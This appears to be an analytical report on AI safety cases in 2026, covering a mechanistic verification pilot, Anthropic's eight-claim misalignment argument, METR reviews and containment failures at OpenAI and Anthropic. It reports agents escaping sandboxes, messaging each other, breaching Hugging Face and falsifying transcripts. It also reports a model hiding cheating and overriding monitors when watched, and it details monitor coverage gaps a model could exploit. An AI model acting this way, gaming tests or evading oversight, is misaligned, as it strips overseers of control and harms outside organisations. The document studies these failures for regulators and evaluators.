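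The ablation must have an effect of at least 1.5 standard deviations of the refusal-rate distribution. Seth and Sankarapu do not specify how to measure that distribution, but one way would be to compare batches of prompts. If the model refused 99% of dangerous requests on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points between batches, removing the components would have to lower the refusal rate by at least 0.6 points. The difference between the model before and after safety training only has to be greater than zero.

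In P4, the verifier reproduces each result inside a trusted execution environment, which is hardware that runs a computation in isolation and can attest to what it ran. The weights and training data stay sealed inside. The verifier follows the developer's published code and logs any departure from it. For the refusal claim, the verifier would run its own prompts through the sealed model, score them with the developer's probe and repeat the ablation.

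P5 sets a limit in advance on how much computation the verifier can use, for example the amount one Nvidia H100 data-centre chip can do in a day. This protects the developer from rising costs and stops the verifier from running test after test until something fails. The limit is tight for a large model. At the usual two bytes per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes, but a standard H100 has only 80 gigabytes of memory, so the verifier would probably have to use several chips for a few hours each.

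Finally, P6 requires the verifier to publish a report whatever the outcome, with the evidence, the thresholds and a verdict of "reproduced", "partially reproduced" or "not reproduced". The public might learn, for instance, that the verifier reproduced the refusal rate and the probe result but not the ablation result.

Seth and Sankarapu hope that by 2028 a developer will be able to submit a certificate from a 72-hour audit of this kind under the EU's AI Act. An audit that short could keep up with current releases. According to Gangwar, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and two other GPT-6 models in September 2026.

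### What a pass would be worth

The example's obvious weakness is that ordinary tests can measure refusal. SecureBio found the fall in refusals by making requests and counting the answers, and it delivered its preliminary findings four days after receiving access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26. In Seth and Sankarapu's table, a claim about reliable refusal fits best under robustness, where mechanistic evidence is "not needed". P1 also excludes the claims that motivated the pilot, because no set of prompts lets a verifier decide case by case whether a model has a hidden objective.

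Refusal is still a good place to begin because the verifier can check the answer independently, and should not trust a probe on a hard claim if it fails on an easy one. Internal evidence may add something even for refusal. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment by Qingyu Yin and colleagues in which probes on reasoning models detected a sharp drop in the intention to refuse partway through the reasoning, before the model answered.

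Success with refusal would not automatically carry over to hidden objectives, because developers can collect as many refusals as they like to train a probe but may have no examples of the objective they are looking for.

The floors are also less demanding than they look. If a probe's scores for dangerous and harmless prompts follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.95 means it catches only about half of the dangerous prompts at a false-positive rate of 1%. The deception probes mentioned earlier, whose results Seth and Sankarapu used to set their floor, had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 and caught 95–99% at that rate. Detecting dangerous biology questions is a different task, though, and may well be easier.

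In the ablation example, a drop in refusals from 99% to 98.4% of requests would meet the floor of 1.5 standard deviations. Chance alone would push about 7% of batches that far below the average. A developer that tried hundreds of components could find some that passed by luck, although most of these would fail on the verifier's fresh prompts. P2 also requires the refusal rate to fall below a threshold, which would help if the verifier set a low one.

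The before-and-after floor is the weakest, because random variation would produce a positive result about half the time even if safety training had made no difference to the probe's signal. A verifier could fix all three floors by choosing stricter figures and requiring a minimum sample size, so these faults in the draft don't undermine the idea.

A developer could also train its model specifically to meet the floors, and stricter floors would not prevent this. It might give the model a signal that a probe reads easily, or a distinct group of components for the ablation to target, even if neither did much to keep the model safe in use. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge this risk but argue that three lines of evidence are harder to game than one. That is true if each line requires a separate trick, but a developer that trained a compact refusal mechanism into the model late in training might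 satisfy all three at once.

The ablation test might even penalise a safer design. If several parts of a model could each trigger a refusal, removing one would change little, and the developer would have to find and remove the whole set to meet the floor. A model that depended on one small group of components would pass easily, but an attacker who obtained the weights could also disable its refusals more easily. Seth and Sankarapu warn that the techniques for auditing a refusal mechanism can also help someone switch it off.

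Model size is a further obstacle. They consider probes and smaller patching experiments feasible today in secure hardware for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but consider full activation patching infeasible there for "frontier-class" models of 405 billion parameters or more, because it would require too much extra computation. The pilot would therefore probably start without the models that worry regulators most.

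Comparing the model before and after safety training is also not feasible for now, because it requires the base model, which companies are reluctant to share. An early pilot would therefore have two of the three lines of internal evidence. Even the certificate that Seth and Sankarapu imagine for 2028 would contain only the AUROC, the ablation effect and a code identifying the secure environment.

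This matters for their answer to what they call the strongest objection, that the pilot might replace one kind of fragile assurance with another. A verifier could reproduce a probe's result perfectly even if the signal had nothing to do with what keeps the model safe. They reply that agreement between independent lines of evidence justifies more confidence than any single method, but this reply is weaker with only two lines. The lines are also less independent than they seem, because the same developer produces both and the verifier reruns that developer's code, so every reproduction could repeat the same error.

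Their other reply is more persuasive. If the pilot cannot make mechanistic evidence reproducible to the required level, they want governments to narrow the claims that developers must support rather than adopt a weaker substitute as the standard. A regulator might then stop asking a developer to show that its model has no hidden objective, and instead ask which methods the developer used to look for one and how often those methods miss. It could also rely more on deployment conditions. A sceptic could support the pilot on these terms, since failure would also be useful to the regulator. This reply also answers the complaint that the science is too immature, because the pilot is voluntary and no developer's licence would depend on it.

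Seth and Sankarapu also list findings over the next two or three years that would change their minds. One is that evaluators routinely catch hidden-objective failures before release without mechanistic evidence. The GPT-6.1 Astra decision is at most weak evidence of this, because that model showed its deception openly in tests. Another is that internal evidence is no better than well-designed behavioural tests at telling aligned models from sophisticated misaligned ones. A pilot on refusal could not produce that result, because the comparison would need models that the testers already knew to be misaligned.

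### Known cases and inspectable designs

In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) argued that developers of high-risk AI should have to show that they keep risks below thresholds set by a regulator. They gave 1 in 100,000 as an illustrative threshold for both AI-enabled biological weapons and widespread loss of control over AI. They suggested that regulators draw on evidence about a model's outputs, internals and training.

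For the internals, they proposed a test with two models. One follows its developer's instructions, and the other follows them only when it believes it is being watched. The testers select situations in which both models give identical outputs, so the developer has to tell them apart from internal evidence alone. Someone guessing on 20 such pairs would get them all right about once in a million attempts. The testers could expand the test to 100 models without telling the developer how many are deceptive, and they would repeat it in different settings.

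This would fill much of the gap in the pilot. If testers plant a hidden objective in a model, they know the right answer and can check whether a tool finds it. A verifier could therefore require a tool to pass this test before a developer uses it to support a claim that a model has no hidden objective. The value of the result would still depend on how closely the planted objectives resembled any that arose by accident. In 2024 Wasil and colleagues knew of no finding from mechanistic research that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument, but that judgement now looks dated after experiments on planted objectives.

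Wasil and colleagues also suggested testing whether developers can predict what a model will do in new situations. This would catch a developer that could give a convincing account of its model without understanding it. They cited Richard Feynman's comments on the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. Engineers had seen unexpected erosion on earlier flights, and Feynman argued that the absence of a catastrophe on those flights did not guarantee safety while nobody fully understood the cause.

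Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, want developers to build models that are easier to understand by design. Such a model would have separable parts and keep unalterable records that let auditors trace an output to the computations behind it. Certifiers could repeat a standard intervention on each new version and check that the same components still responded in the same way. Insurers could examine how robust the safety-critical components were before setting a price. Two of the three also wrote the pilot proposal, so the paper is not independent support for it.

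Sengupta and colleagues accept that designing for inspection trades off against a model's raw capacity, and that competing companies may resist transparency. Designing for inspection would also make gaming harder to recognise, because a developer that built a compact refusal mechanism to help auditors might produce a very similar model to one that built it to pass the floors. Sengupta and colleagues also warn of "explanation theater", persuasive accounts of a model that fail under scrutiny, and note that several explanations may fit the same behaviour. An auditor could guard against this by asking the developer to predict, before each intervention, how the model's behaviour will change.

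## The case for arguing from both

A developer usually has some evidence about its model and some about how the model runs. It can put both into one safety case, and neither has to be conclusive. A regulator may be fairly sure that a model has no hidden objective, and fairly sure that monitoring would catch a model that had one, and decide that together these make the risk acceptable. The developer then has to show how the claims depend on each other, and in particular whether one would still hold if another were false.

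### Four types of argument

Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments available to a developer into four types.

| Type | What the developer argues | What the claim is about |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without safeguards | The model |
| Control | The system could not cause a catastrophe given the safeguards in place | The deployment, with an assumption about the model's abilities |
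| Trustworthiness | The system could cause a catastrophe but reliably behaves as intended | The model |
| Deference | AI advisers with a record of good judgement consider the system safe | The advisers, and through them the model |

They expect developers to depend more on the types lower in the table as AI systems become more capable. Inability is the simplest claim to test, but it becomes harder to support with new models, and the tests become less informative. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it is less confident in an assessment of Model 2, its strongest internal model, because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

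A single safety case can use different types of argument for different routes to harm. A developer might argue that its model cannot design a new pathogen, that monitoring keeps the model under control when it writes code, and that the model is trustworthy enough to advise customers without supervision.

Deference is meant for systems whose work people can no longer judge for themselves. Anthropic took a small step in this direction by including a review by Claude in its August report. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Claude's review raised the concern that training might have fitted the models to the alignment assessment. None of Anthropic's claims rests on Claude's opinion. A regulator who wanted to rely on that opinion would need separate evidence that the reviewer was trustworthy, and one Claude model might share the faults of another.

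### Anthropic's eight claims

That report's chapter on misalignment is probably the fullest published attempt to combine these arguments. It covers Mythos 5 and Model 2, both of which Anthropic's staff use heavily. The company considers eight pathways to catastrophe. A model could undermine safety research by withholding effort or by targeted sabotage. It could plant backdoors in code, or poison training data, to help a future misaligned model. It could copy itself out of the company or set up an unauthorised deployment inside it. It could also interfere with research at other AI developers or with decisions in major governments.

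Anthropic calls misalignment "pervasive" if it appears across a broad range of inputs, so that training or testing would probably reveal it. Misalignment is "context-dependent" if it appears only under conditions narrow enough for testers to miss. It is "known" if the company has reason to think it exists, and "severe" if it could contribute to one of the eight pathways. This gives three kinds to assess: known, unknown pervasive, and unknown context-dependent. For each of them:

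risk = probability that the misalignment exists × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

The first two factors mainly concern the model, and the third mainly concerns the protocol. As thezvi points out, the formula is true by definition, so any disagreement is about the factors' values. Anthropic defends these values with eight claims, paraphrased here.

| Claim | What Anthropic argues | What it is about |
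|---|---|---|
| 1 | The models probably lack strong covert capabilities | The model's abilities, measured against the protocol |
| 2 | Known misalignment has a low expected harm | The model |
| 3 | Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | The model |
| 4 | Unknown severe context-dependent misalignment has a low expected harm | The model |
| 5 | Safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | The protocol |
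| 6 | Safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment | The protocol |
| 7 | The threat modelling is sufficient | The list of pathways |
| 8 | The risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | People with access to training, and the safeguards around it |

**Claim 1.** Anthropic defines covert capabilities as the ability to deliberately undermine oversight without leaving signs the company would notice. Its evidence is that the models are bad at reasoning without writing the reasoning down, leaving incriminating thoughts out of what they write, disguising their actions, and choosing the right moment to act. This is a narrow inability argument, because the models may still be able to do a great deal of damage openly.

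Most of the other claims depend on Claim 1, and Anthropic accepts that many of them would fail if it were false. Anthropic argues that some forms of misalignment are unlikely because it has seen no sign of them, which assumes that signs would have appeared. thezvi thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now but is sceptical of the evidence because it comes from evaluations, which a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise. Anthropic also disclosed that it had exposed its models' written reasoning to grading during training, which can teach a model to leave things out of that reasoning.

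**Claim 2.** Anthropic has already observed some misalignment, so it argues that the harm is small rather than that the probability is low. It says the models were trying to complete their tasks and did nothing catastrophic. The threat model excludes sloppy work and honest mistakes. thezvi accepts the claim for catastrophic harm but considers the focus on intentional harm too narrow, because much of the damage in OpenAI's Hugging Face incident was incidental to what the agents were trying to do.

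Four lines of evidence support Claim 3. Anthropic considers unknown pervasive misalignment "unlikely" given either its experience with earlier models or its alignment assessment, and only "somewhat unlikely" given either its experiments in deliberately training misaligned models or what it knows about how it trained the models being assessed. From all four, it concludes that such misalignment is "very unlikely".

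Whether that step is sound depends on how independent the four lines of evidence are. Suppose a reviewer starts with odds of 1 to 4 that a model is pervasively misaligned, and each line is three times as likely to look reassuring if the model is not pervasively misaligned as it is if the model is. Four independent reassuring lines would reduce the odds by a factor of 81, to 1 to 324, which is a probability of about 0.3%. If all four looked reassuring for the same reason, they would count as one line, and the probability would be about 8%.

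The true figure presumably falls somewhere between. The argument from earlier models depends on Claim 1, since a model that could hide its misalignment would have left no record of it. The argument from training depends less on that claim. For example, Anthropic has Claude Mythos check whether any of its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks used in training, reward a model for seeking power. This check does not require the trained model to reveal anything about itself. According to thezvi, its weakness is that it relies on the model doing each task as the designers intended, when a flawed or impossible task may reward a shortcut that nobody foresaw.

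On **Claim 4**, Anthropic makes similar arguments with less confidence, and one of its own experiments shows why. Researchers trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue reward by whatever means worked. The model cheated more often when it had some idea that a grader existed. When researchers presented an impossible coding task as a test for cheating, it cheated significantly less, and often explained in its reasoning that the test rewarded not cheating. When they told it that they would check for cheating, it often tried to hide what it had done or override the monitor. It looked fairly well aligned when no grader or reward was in view.

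An assessor who tested only those last situations could have passed a model that its makers had deliberately corrupted. Anthropic therefore also argues that a catastrophe would require a model to get many things right in a row, and that current models are not capable enough to do so. This argument relies on inability again, and it is the part of Claim 4 most likely to stop holding with the next model. thezvi also doubts that context-dependent misalignment is the milder kind, because a model might be misaligned only when it is confident that nobody is testing it.

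For reversible threats from models used inside the company, Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would try to cause harm more than once, that monitors would cover some of these attempts and detect at least one, and that the company would then prevent the harm.

The monitors cover some activity more thoroughly than others. One, based on Claude Opus 4.6, reads all output that includes written reasoning and comes from the most common agent software. Another, based on Claude Opus 4.8, reads both prompts and outputs, but only for a quarter of the potentially significant actions taken through common coding tools. Anthropic samples 0.2% of other internal traffic in which a model seems to be using tools through the company's API. A second stage cuts false alarms about 185-fold, but in two cases it also discarded most of the genuine alarms. Researchers read around 50 records a week by hand.

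If the Opus 4.8 monitor alone recognised half the harmful actions it read, a model that made one attempt through a common coding tool would have a 12.5% chance of being caught. A model that made 20 independent attempts would have a 93% chance of being caught at least once. If the same monitor covered the traffic sampled at 0.2%, the chance of catching any of 20 attempts would be only 2%.

The protocol's strength therefore depends on the model trying repeatedly and not favouring the places where few monitors look. Anthropic acknowledges that a model with enough awareness of its situation could predict some of these gaps. When the company asked its models to guess the most important weaknesses in the monitoring, none named them. This is somewhat reassuring, although a model planning to use a gap would have good reason not to mention it.

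For irreversible threats, Anthropic focuses on a model that copies itself out or runs a persistent unauthorised deployment, and expects to catch either before catastrophe follows. thezvi finds this expectation unconvincing for a model that has already escaped. Anthropic considers use by outside customers a smaller source of risk than use by its own staff.

Anthropic spends about ten pages on Claim 5 and less than one on Claim 6, which concerns the worst case. The formula must use the share of harm that safeguards would fail to prevent in a world where the misalignment exists. If pervasive misalignment exists and is still unknown, it has already got past training, testing and early monitoring. thezvi rejects Claim 6 for this reason. Claim 6 is weak, though, so the argument depends mostly on Claim 3.

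The remaining claims, 7 and 8, cover what the formula leaves out. Claim 7 is that the eight pathways capture enough of the risk. thezvi compares this to testing a student on questions they have already seen. A company that has prepared for eight particular threats has not shown how it would cope with a ninth. Claim 8 concerns people or AI systems that corrupt a model on purpose. Anthropic argues that inserting a capable backdoor without detection would be difficult, and that few people would have a motive to cause a catastrophe. But someone could insert a flaw for a modest purpose and cause far more harm than they intended.

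### From the claims to a rating

Anthropic expresses its ratings in words, so the numbers below are invented to show how the parts combine. A harm of 1 means a full catastrophe. The factors in each cell follow the order of the formula.

| Kind of misalignment | If Claim 1 is true | If Claim 1 is false |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 1 × 0.003 × 0.1 = 0.0003 | 1 × 0.003 × 0.5 = 0.0015 |
| Unknown pervasive | 0.002 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0005 | 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.009 |
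| Unknown context-dependent | 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0002 | 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.005 |
| Total | 0.001 | 0.0155 |

Arguing from both is attractive because, if Claim 1 is true, the probabilities multiply, so fairly ordinary evidence about the model and fairly ordinary safeguards together give a small risk. If Claim 1 is false, the model may be hiding its aims and may also get past the monitors, so both sets of numbers get worse at once. With a 5% chance that Claim 1 is false, the expected harm is about 0.0017, and nearly half of it comes from that 5%. A reviewer with a week would do better to test Claim 1 than to check whether a monitor catches 90% or 95% of attempts.

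The August report emphasizes this premise more than the February report did. In February, Anthropic began the argument with prior expectations, based on earlier models and training incentives, and then turned to the alignment assessment. In August, it began with covert capabilities and moved this material into the support for Claim 3.

Most of Anthropic's evidence about the model appears to be behavioural, including test results, records of earlier models, observed misconduct and experiments with deliberately misaligned models. Its knowledge of the training process is neither behavioural nor drawn from the model's internals. The clearest internal evidence comes from a technique called NLA and bears on whether the models recognised that they were being evaluated in the tests behind Claim 1. thezvi finds this evidence somewhat reassuring. Calculating the percentage of evidence that is behavioural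 would not be very informative, because one good internal result on evaluation awareness could change how much weight hundreds of test scores deserve.

Anthropic relies mostly on behavioural evidence, even though it defines misalignment as a latent property of a particular computation, which can be present even when the output looks harmless. Its test is how a reasonable person would judge the computation if they fully understood the situation, perhaps with interpretability tools that do not exist yet. Anthropic does plan for its alignment assessments to "meaningfully" incorporate mechanistic work by the time its models reach its threshold for automating research.

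Anthropic's overall risk rating has worsened during 2026. In April, it judged the overall risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models", and said it needed to speed up its work on safeguards. In August, it raised the rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Besides OpenAI's break-in, there were incidents at Anthropic, including evaluations in which its models had unintended internet access.

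No single term in the formula accounts for the change. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but chose "low" because it had become less certain of them. thezvi points out that Claim 8 would have required "low" anyway. The total risk includes the risk from engineered misalignment, which Anthropic rates as "low", so the total cannot be lower than that. thezvi would lean towards "medium", but nobody has strictly defined the three ratings, so it is hard to say how much the two assessments differ. A regulator with a numerical threshold, such as the 0.1% in Clymer and colleagues' example, could not tell from the word "low" whether the models met it.

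### What outside reviewers added

Anthropic had published a narrower assessment in February of whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the organisations using it. METR (2026) reviewed two versions, dated February 11 and March 3. METR doubted that the alignment assessment was sensitive enough to detect the misalignment it was meant to find. It gave weight to the model's weeks of public use without a major incident, which was not part of Anthropic's argument.

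A record like that is useful because it does not depend on anyone's test design. But it is evidence about the model and its safeguards together, so it cannot show which of them prevented trouble. By Bloomfield and Rushby's rule, a month without failure on its own supports only about even odds of another. Public use is also a poor guide to the setting that worries Anthropic most, in which a model works on the company's own code and research. A misaligned model that acted only when a rare opportunity arose would have produced the same record.

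For the March review, METR could compare Anthropic's statements with its own evidence. It had measured the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete with a given reliability. METR also had early results from several unreleased evaluations. Anthropic gave it an unredacted version of the report.

The October review of the August report's misalignment chapter had a thinner basis, and Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing. During the company's check, the reviewers made minor changes in response to its comments but changed none of their conclusions. METR expects different terms for future work because Anthropic has announced wider access for independent evaluators.

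Reviewers who have only the developer's report can still find a gap between two claims or a conclusion stronger than its evidence. For instance, they could work out that Claim 8 limits how low the total can go. But they cannot tell whether the monitor's detection rate is accurate or whether the company left out an awkward result. Being unable to check these things matters more for a combined argument than for a simple one, because an error in a shared premise like Claim 1 spreads to most of the other claims.

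METR took a different approach to the same problem in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published on May 19, 2026. The report was a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between February 16 and March 16. METR studied the companies' most capable internal models and received non-public information, including how staff used the models. METR says that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

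The assessment concerned rogue deployments, in which agents run autonomously without human knowledge. METR asked whether the agents had the means, the motive and the opportunity. These correspond closely to three of Clymer and colleagues' types of argument. A developer uses an inability argument to show that agents lack the means, a trustworthiness argument to show that they lack the motive, and a control argument to show that they lack the opportunity. An agent needs means, motive and opportunity, so the developer needs to rule out only one. If each had at most a 10% chance of being present, the chance of all three would be at most 10%, or at most 0.1% if they were independent.

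80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes how a red-teamer spent three weeks inside Anthropic, imagining he was an evil Claude and trying to work out how to launch a rogue deployment without being caught. Its discussion of opportunity covers "YOLO mode", in which an agent acts without asking a person to approve each step. An employee who turns this on to save time weakens the control argument.

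METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. This is compatible with Anthropic's rating of "very low" at the time, because a minimal deployment is far less serious than a catastrophe, and Anthropic's own pathway requires a persistent deployment. But the finding limits which arguments a developer can use. If agents plausibly have the ability and motive to start a minimal deployment, the developer must either rely on limiting their opportunity or show that the deployment would not last or could do little harm.

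Because METR covered four companies, it could also apply one set of questions to all of them. Anthropic's eight claims follow its own definitions, and a regulator would struggle to compare developers' risks if each developer organised its report differently. Means, motive and opportunity could serve as a common outline, and each company could supply its own evidence under each heading.

### Whether companies can make the case well enough

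Safety engineers have made safety cases for decades, and some of them are critical of the AI versions. Feakins, Habli and Morgan argued in 2026 that AI researchers had borrowed the safety case from older industries without enough of the method behind it. Engineers in those industries normally begin with a systematic study of hazards during design, and revise the case as the system and its use change.

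The August report is open to this criticism. Anthropic published it on August 14, but it describes the situation on July 15, when staff were already using both models. The eight pathways are carefully considered, but they cover only ways a model might deliberately do harm, not everything that might go wrong, and the Hugging Face incident fell partly outside them.

Anthropic now partly addresses this problem by reviewing a model before staff begin to use it. It also started Model 2 with a limited internal deployment in places with better controls. A safety engineer would want something close to this, because evidence from a restricted stage can inform the decision to widen use. However, the early review is much shorter than the full one, consists mostly of discussions among senior people, and takes most or all of its evidence from earlier versions of the model. OpenAI's September guidelines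 call for documentation even earlier, before a major training run continues.

A defender of the AI versions could add that the older methods need adapting for a model that may behave better when inspected, the problem that Clymer and colleagues' control argument addresses. The engineers' point about method still holds. A red team can look for deliberate attacks while other staff study accidents and misunderstandings, and a complete case would need both.

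Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, has a more basic doubt. He thinks that if powerful AI arrives soon, companies are unlikely to produce high-assurance safety cases, meaning thorough arguments that the risk is very low. They may not know how to make such an argument in time, and a company that couldn't make one would have to slow down when its competitors might not. Later events partly support him. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration. Anthropic's most detailed argument supports a rating in words, and the company says that a central premise of the argument may be wrong.

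Regulators still have reason to ask for these arguments. When a developer has to write down its claims, outsiders can dispute them, and a regulator can respond to a weak case by requiring tighter conditions or refusing permission. After reading the August report, thezvi was slightly less confident that the risk was low, having expected stronger arguments. He still welcomed the report because Anthropic had disclosed a good deal of alarming information it could have withheld.

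## Do deployment protocols stay in force?

Most of the risk in a control-based argument is that the protocol fails. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed such failures in 2026, in enough detail to show roughly what went wrong and how long it took to notice.

### The Hugging Face incident

ExploitGym tests whether a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI runs it with some safeguards off to measure the most a model can do, so safety during the test depends heavily on containment. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, where OpenAI intended it to have no access to the internet or to other agents. But the agents could fetch software from an internal service they all shared, and that service could reach the internet.

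Both conditions failed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message between agents to May 12 and the first unintended internet access through the shared service to May 26, both during training runs. In July, agents taking ExploitGym did the same and then attacked Hugging Face. Between July 11 and 13, they ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

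OpenAI had several chances to prevent this. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and reaching the internet. On June 27, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue. After an outage on July 4, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the shared service. They took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses they knew about and restarted the tests on July 7. A day later, agents were back on the internet. The leaders handling the July response did not realize that the message board existed or why it mattered, although other staff had seen it weeks earlier.

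Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its data. On July 19, an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems started an investigation, which on July 20 linked that activity to the break-in.

OpenAI's monitors for models' written reasoning did not run on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident. An alert also achieves little if staff let the run continue, as they did in June.

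Three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents seem mainly to have wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. Many had impossible tasks. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An inspector examining the network would probably not have checked whether the tasks could be solved.

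Losing isolation between agents made the loss of isolation from the internet much worse. Suppose each of 10,000 agents has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. If one does and the agents cannot communicate, there will probably be only one or two escapes, but if the first can tell the others how it got out, there may be hundreds. A safety case that multiplies the risk for one agent by the number of agents would not account for this spread.

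Inspections that rely on records may also be unreliable, because agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. The two statements may concern different records, and a regulator would need to find out whether they do. OpenAI has since required transcripts to be stored in a form nobody can alter, but this does not help if an entry was false when the system recorded it.

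OpenAI set the investigation's scope, which excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems and the planned repairs. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though Wijk and colleagues say the report notes any redactions important to their conclusions. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.

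### OpenAI's repairs

OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs on July 20, and by July 25 it had halted all training and use of the model mainly responsible. On August 18, it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold longer, until August 28, when OpenAI restarted it after setting new safety and security requirements.

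The September lapse came just over three weeks later, when an agent in training reached an outside chatbot and OpenAI again suspended training of its most capable models. On October 23, the company described a rebuilt containment system with offline environments and several layers of isolation. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that reinforcement learning and internal use of the most advanced models had resumed by that date.

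OpenAI lists communication across isolated tasks among the weaknesses that its models found when they attacked the new containment. The same kind of failure had begun in May, but this time OpenAI found it by testing. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI, in its November statement, drew the wider lesson from July that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

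### Anthropic's lapses

On July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began reviewing its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs and describes three incidents, the earliest in April, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models were working in test environments from an outside partner, Irregular. Anthropic had told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access without either company knowing.

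The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. In one incident, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. The public registry's security systems removed the package after about an hour.

While gathering transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic came across a set that the first review had missed, and found a fourth incident in it, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

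That is less reassuring than the size of the search suggests. A search that detected only 47% of such incidents would still have about a 5% chance of finding all four. So the result shows with 95% confidence only that the search catches about half or more, even if the four are typical of those it might miss. Anthropic also knew what the four looked like before it began the search.

Anthropic also changed its view of the fault. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It later found that the models had been reckless and that their reasoning was biased towards reasons to continue. Claude Mythos 5, for instance, kept concluding that it was in a simulation despite considerable evidence that it was not.

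Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the three original incidents. The monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. Those that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, which concerned Anthropic most, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the situation as not real.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic concedes that it had depended mainly on one safeguard, the setup of the test environment. Its monitoring work had left out evaluations, especially those run by third parties. Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. It now asks partners to check that the sandbox is closed before each test, confirm that the task can be solved, and monitor runs as they happen.

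The longest lapse was in a safeguard against misuse, not in containment. In May 2025, Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* cites the company's August risk report, which disclosed that the classifiers had not covered contractors' conversations until April 2026. The gap affected 133 million exchanges over about eleven months, or roughly 400,000 a day. The protocol had never been in force for those conversations, because the gap had existed since the safeguard was introduced.

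### Where the faults lay

These lapses call for different remedies. A design fault means a safeguard could not do its job even when it worked as planned. An operational fault means people set it up or ran it wrongly. A scope fault leaves some activity uncovered, and a detection fault lets a lapse go unnoticed.

| Lapse | Kind of fault | How long it lasted | Would an inspector have seen it on paper? |
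|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents could reach each other and the internet | Design | May 12 to July 20, with a break in early July | Partly: the shared service was visible, but some of its flaws were unknown |
| OpenAI's reasoning monitors did not run on the ExploitGym tests | Scope | Until after the July incident | Yes, if the protocol listed what the monitors covered |
| OpenAI's staff saw warning signs but did not escalate them or stop the tests for good | Operation | Late May to July 19 | No |
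| Anthropic's partner left internet access open | Operation | January or earlier to July 23, perhaps with breaks | No: on paper, the environment was closed |
| Anthropic's first review missed a set of transcripts | Detection | July to August | Only by comparing the list of reviewed runs with a full list |
| Anthropic's weapons classifiers did not cover contractors | Scope | About eleven months | Only if the protocol listed contractors separately |

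Faults of scope take the least work to find. An inspector could ask for a table of every way that people and programs use a model, with the safeguards that apply to each. Contractors and outside test partners would need their own rows, and the inspector could ask about any empty cell. Random sampling might also have revealed the classifier gap, if the sample had included contractors' conversations.

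Operational faults need practical tests. An inspector can check whether an environment is closed by trying to connect to the internet from inside it. The inspector can also trigger an alert without notice to see whether staff respond by stopping the run. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts addresses the mistake made in June, but only a drill or a real alert will show whether staff follow it.

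The design fault is the hardest to find in advance. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox, but the agents used flaws that nobody knew about. Even without knowing of these flaws, a reviewer could have objected to a shared service that linked thousands of supposedly isolated agents and had its own internet connection, because it was a single point of failure.

### Two readings of the record

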